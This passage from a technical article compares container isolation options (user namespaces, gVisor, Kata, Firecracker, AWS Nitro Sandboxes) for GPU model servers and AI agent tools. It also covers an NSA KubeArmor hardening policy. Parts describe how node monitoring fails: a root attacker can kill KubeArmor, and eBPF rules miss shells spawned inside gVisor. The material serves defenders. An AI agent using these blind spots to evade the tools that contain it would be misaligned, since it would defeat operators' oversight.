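Writing the policy took hours of experiments, and the NSA warns that it may still have faults. The first version blocked all signals to KubeArmor, including those from systemd, so an administrator could no longer stop the service in the normal way. The next version allowed the signals and logged them, so an attacker with root access can still kill KubeArmor but will leave a record.

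The tutorial covers KubeArmor installed directly on a machine. The NSA notes that a DaemonSet on Kubernetes has different files to protect and more ways for an attacker to get in, so an operator can't copy the policy to a cluster unchanged. SeaBee protects against a malicious or careless administrator, and against an intruder who has stolen an administrator's rights. But it depends on the same kernel as KubeArmor, so a kernel exploit could disable both tools.

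### User namespaces

A stronger boundary reduces what an intruder gains from a kernel flaw, or makes the flaw harder to reach. The choices differ in how well they support GPUs and in how much a tool like KubeArmor can still observe from the node:

| Boundary | GPU support | Main cost | What eBPF tools on the node can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespace | As in an ordinary container, after testing | Volumes must support the mapping of user IDs | The same as in an ordinary container |
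| gVisor | Some NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions | Slower system calls | gVisor's own system calls and network traffic |
| Kata Containers with QEMU | Whole GPUs | Memory for a second kernel, slower start | The virtual machine's process and network traffic |
| Firecracker microVM | None | A second kernel, but a fast start | The virtual machine's process and network traffic |
| AWS Nitro Sandboxes | None | Up to half the compute on some machines | Little or nothing inside the sandbox |

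A user namespace gives a container its own set of user IDs. Root in the container maps to an unprivileged user on the node, so a process that escapes the container has few rights there. Operators enable this by setting `hostUsers: false` in the pod spec. The maintainers of runc recommended user namespaces as a defence against the flaws they fixed in November 2025.

The container still uses the node's kernel, so KubeArmor works as before, but an exploit that gains full control of that kernel still works too. The example server also benefits less from the setting than most pods would, since it already runs as an unprivileged user without capabilities. But the setting has almost no effect on speed. The operator mainly has to check that the file system holding the weights supports user ID mapping, which some network storage may not.

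### gVisor

gVisor acts as a second kernel between the container and the node's kernel, to which it makes only a limited set of system calls. Code that exploits a mistake in Linux's futex code, for example, would reach gVisor's own version of futexes, which doesn't contain that mistake. An attacker would need a flaw in gVisor and then, usually, another in the narrower part of Linux that gVisor uses.

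GPUs weaken this separation. gVisor passes GPU commands to the NVIDIA driver in the node's kernel, so a container may still be able to exploit a flaw in that driver. gVisor also has to handle the commands' format, which NVIDIA changes between releases, as the engineer Landon Clipp explains in KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026). Google, which develops gVisor, therefore has to update it for each new driver and supports only a few types of GPU. Clipp concluded that gVisor didn't work for his GPU service. Operators with a supported GPU and driver can still use it, but they have to wait for gVisor to support each driver update, including security fixes.

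gVisor suits code that an agent writes and runs on an ordinary processor. Kim and Moritz (2026), in *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE*, report starting as many as 100,000 sandboxes in 17.3 seconds across thousands of Google's nodes. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, while those that mostly calculate lose little. gVisor joined KubeArmor at the CNCF's Sandbox level in November 2026, as Bradstock (2026), in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*, announced.

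An eBPF tool on the node can observe much less of a workload that runs inside gVisor. If a process in the sandbox starts a shell, gVisor creates the new process itself. The node's kernel never receives a request to launch `/usr/bin/dash`, so a KubeArmor rule against the shell has nothing to match. File rules may fail too, because gVisor is the process that opens the file on the node, and the path may differ from the one used inside the sandbox. The operator can still restrict the sandbox as a whole, for instance by limiting its network destinations.

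### Kata Containers and microVMs

Kata Containers runs each pod in a lightweight virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. An attacker who takes over this kernel gains control of one pod. To reach other pods, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines, or in the devices it emulates. Kata works with several hypervisors, including QEMU, which emulates many kinds of device, and Firecracker, which emulates very few.

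The operator can hand an entire GPU to the virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver then runs in the guest kernel, so a driver flaw no longer exposes the node's kernel directly. Clipp used this arrangement, with QEMU, for a service that rents GPUs on the same machine to several customers. He had to solve problems that an ordinary cluster doesn't have. NVIDIA's standard Kubernetes software expects to find the driver on the node, but the driver was now in the guest. He also had to keep customers apart on the fast links between GPUs, which required a separate trusted virtual machine to control the links.

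Starting a virtual machine with eight GPUs took Clipp more than 30 minutes at first. Newer kernels and a different way of attaching the GPUs reduced this to minutes. That delay is acceptable for a server that runs for weeks but awkward for one that has to respond to sudden demand. AWS's guide to Kata uses bare-metal machines, which an operator has to rent whole even if it needs only a small part of one.

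Firecracker emulates only five devices and leaves out GPUs to stay fast and simple. Its project page lists a start-up time under 125 milliseconds and less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead per microVM, not counting the memory that the guest's kernel and programs use. An agent's shell and tools can run in a Firecracker microVM while the model runs elsewhere.

An eBPF tool on the node can observe the process that runs the virtual machine, its network traffic and the disk images it opens, but not which program inside the virtual machine opened which file. To enforce the example allowlist there, the operator would have to use a guest kernel with BPF-LSM enabled at boot and run an enforcement tool in the guest. KubeArmor normally runs one copy per node, so this needs a different installation and more memory for each pod. The policy then limits what an intruder can do inside the pod, and the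 virtual machine limits the damage if the intruder defeats the policy by taking over the guest kernel.

### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

In November 2026 Amazon Web Services introduced Nitro Sandboxes, which give a pod on its Kubernetes service its own kernel. To use one, the operator adds the field `runtimeClassName` to the pod description. The sandbox takes its processor time and memory from the machine the customer has rented, but runs beside that machine rather than inside it (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes*). Amazon's Nitro hypervisor, which already separates customers from one another, also separates the sandboxes. The customer doesn't need a bare-metal machine, and Amazon says computing and memory access are nearly as fast as without a sandbox.

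There are two modes. Isolated mode protects the rented machine and the other pods from a compromised sandbox. Confidential mode also protects the sandbox from that machine's administrators and can withhold a secret, such as a decryption key, until the sandbox proves which software it is running.

Amazon doesn't charge extra for the sandboxes, but they can still raise an operator's bill. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that they provide half the compute on machines whose processor cores each run two threads. An operator with a heavy workload on such a machine might therefore have to rent up to twice as much capacity. Each virtual processor supports at most five sandboxes. The sandboxes can't use GPUs, which rules them out for the example vLLM server.

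KubeArmor on the rented machine should observe even less of a Nitro sandbox than of a Kata pod, because the sandbox isn't a process on that machine. That separation also means an intruder who becomes root in the sandbox or takes over its kernel can't reach KubeArmor or the pods it protects.

This kind of boundary also comes closer to Anderson's third demand, because a hypervisor that only divides processors and memory can be far smaller than Linux. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes how Amazon formally verified the part of its hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart, by proving mathematically that the code meets a specification. Nobody could feasibly do the same for the whole Linux kernel and NVIDIA's driver together. Amazon's proof doesn't cover mistakes in the specification or the hardware, and some types of Amazon machine may not use the verified engine.

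For an operator who runs vLLM for a single organisation, the cheapest strong boundary may be to put the model servers on their own nodes. An intruder who takes over such a node's kernel can still steal the weights and users' requests, but won't find a billing database or agent container there. If customers who don't trust one another share one machine's GPUs, Kata with a whole GPU for each customer is worth the extra work. An agent's shell and tools rarely need a GPU, so they can run in gVisor, a microVM or a Nitro sandbox, away from the model server and its weights.
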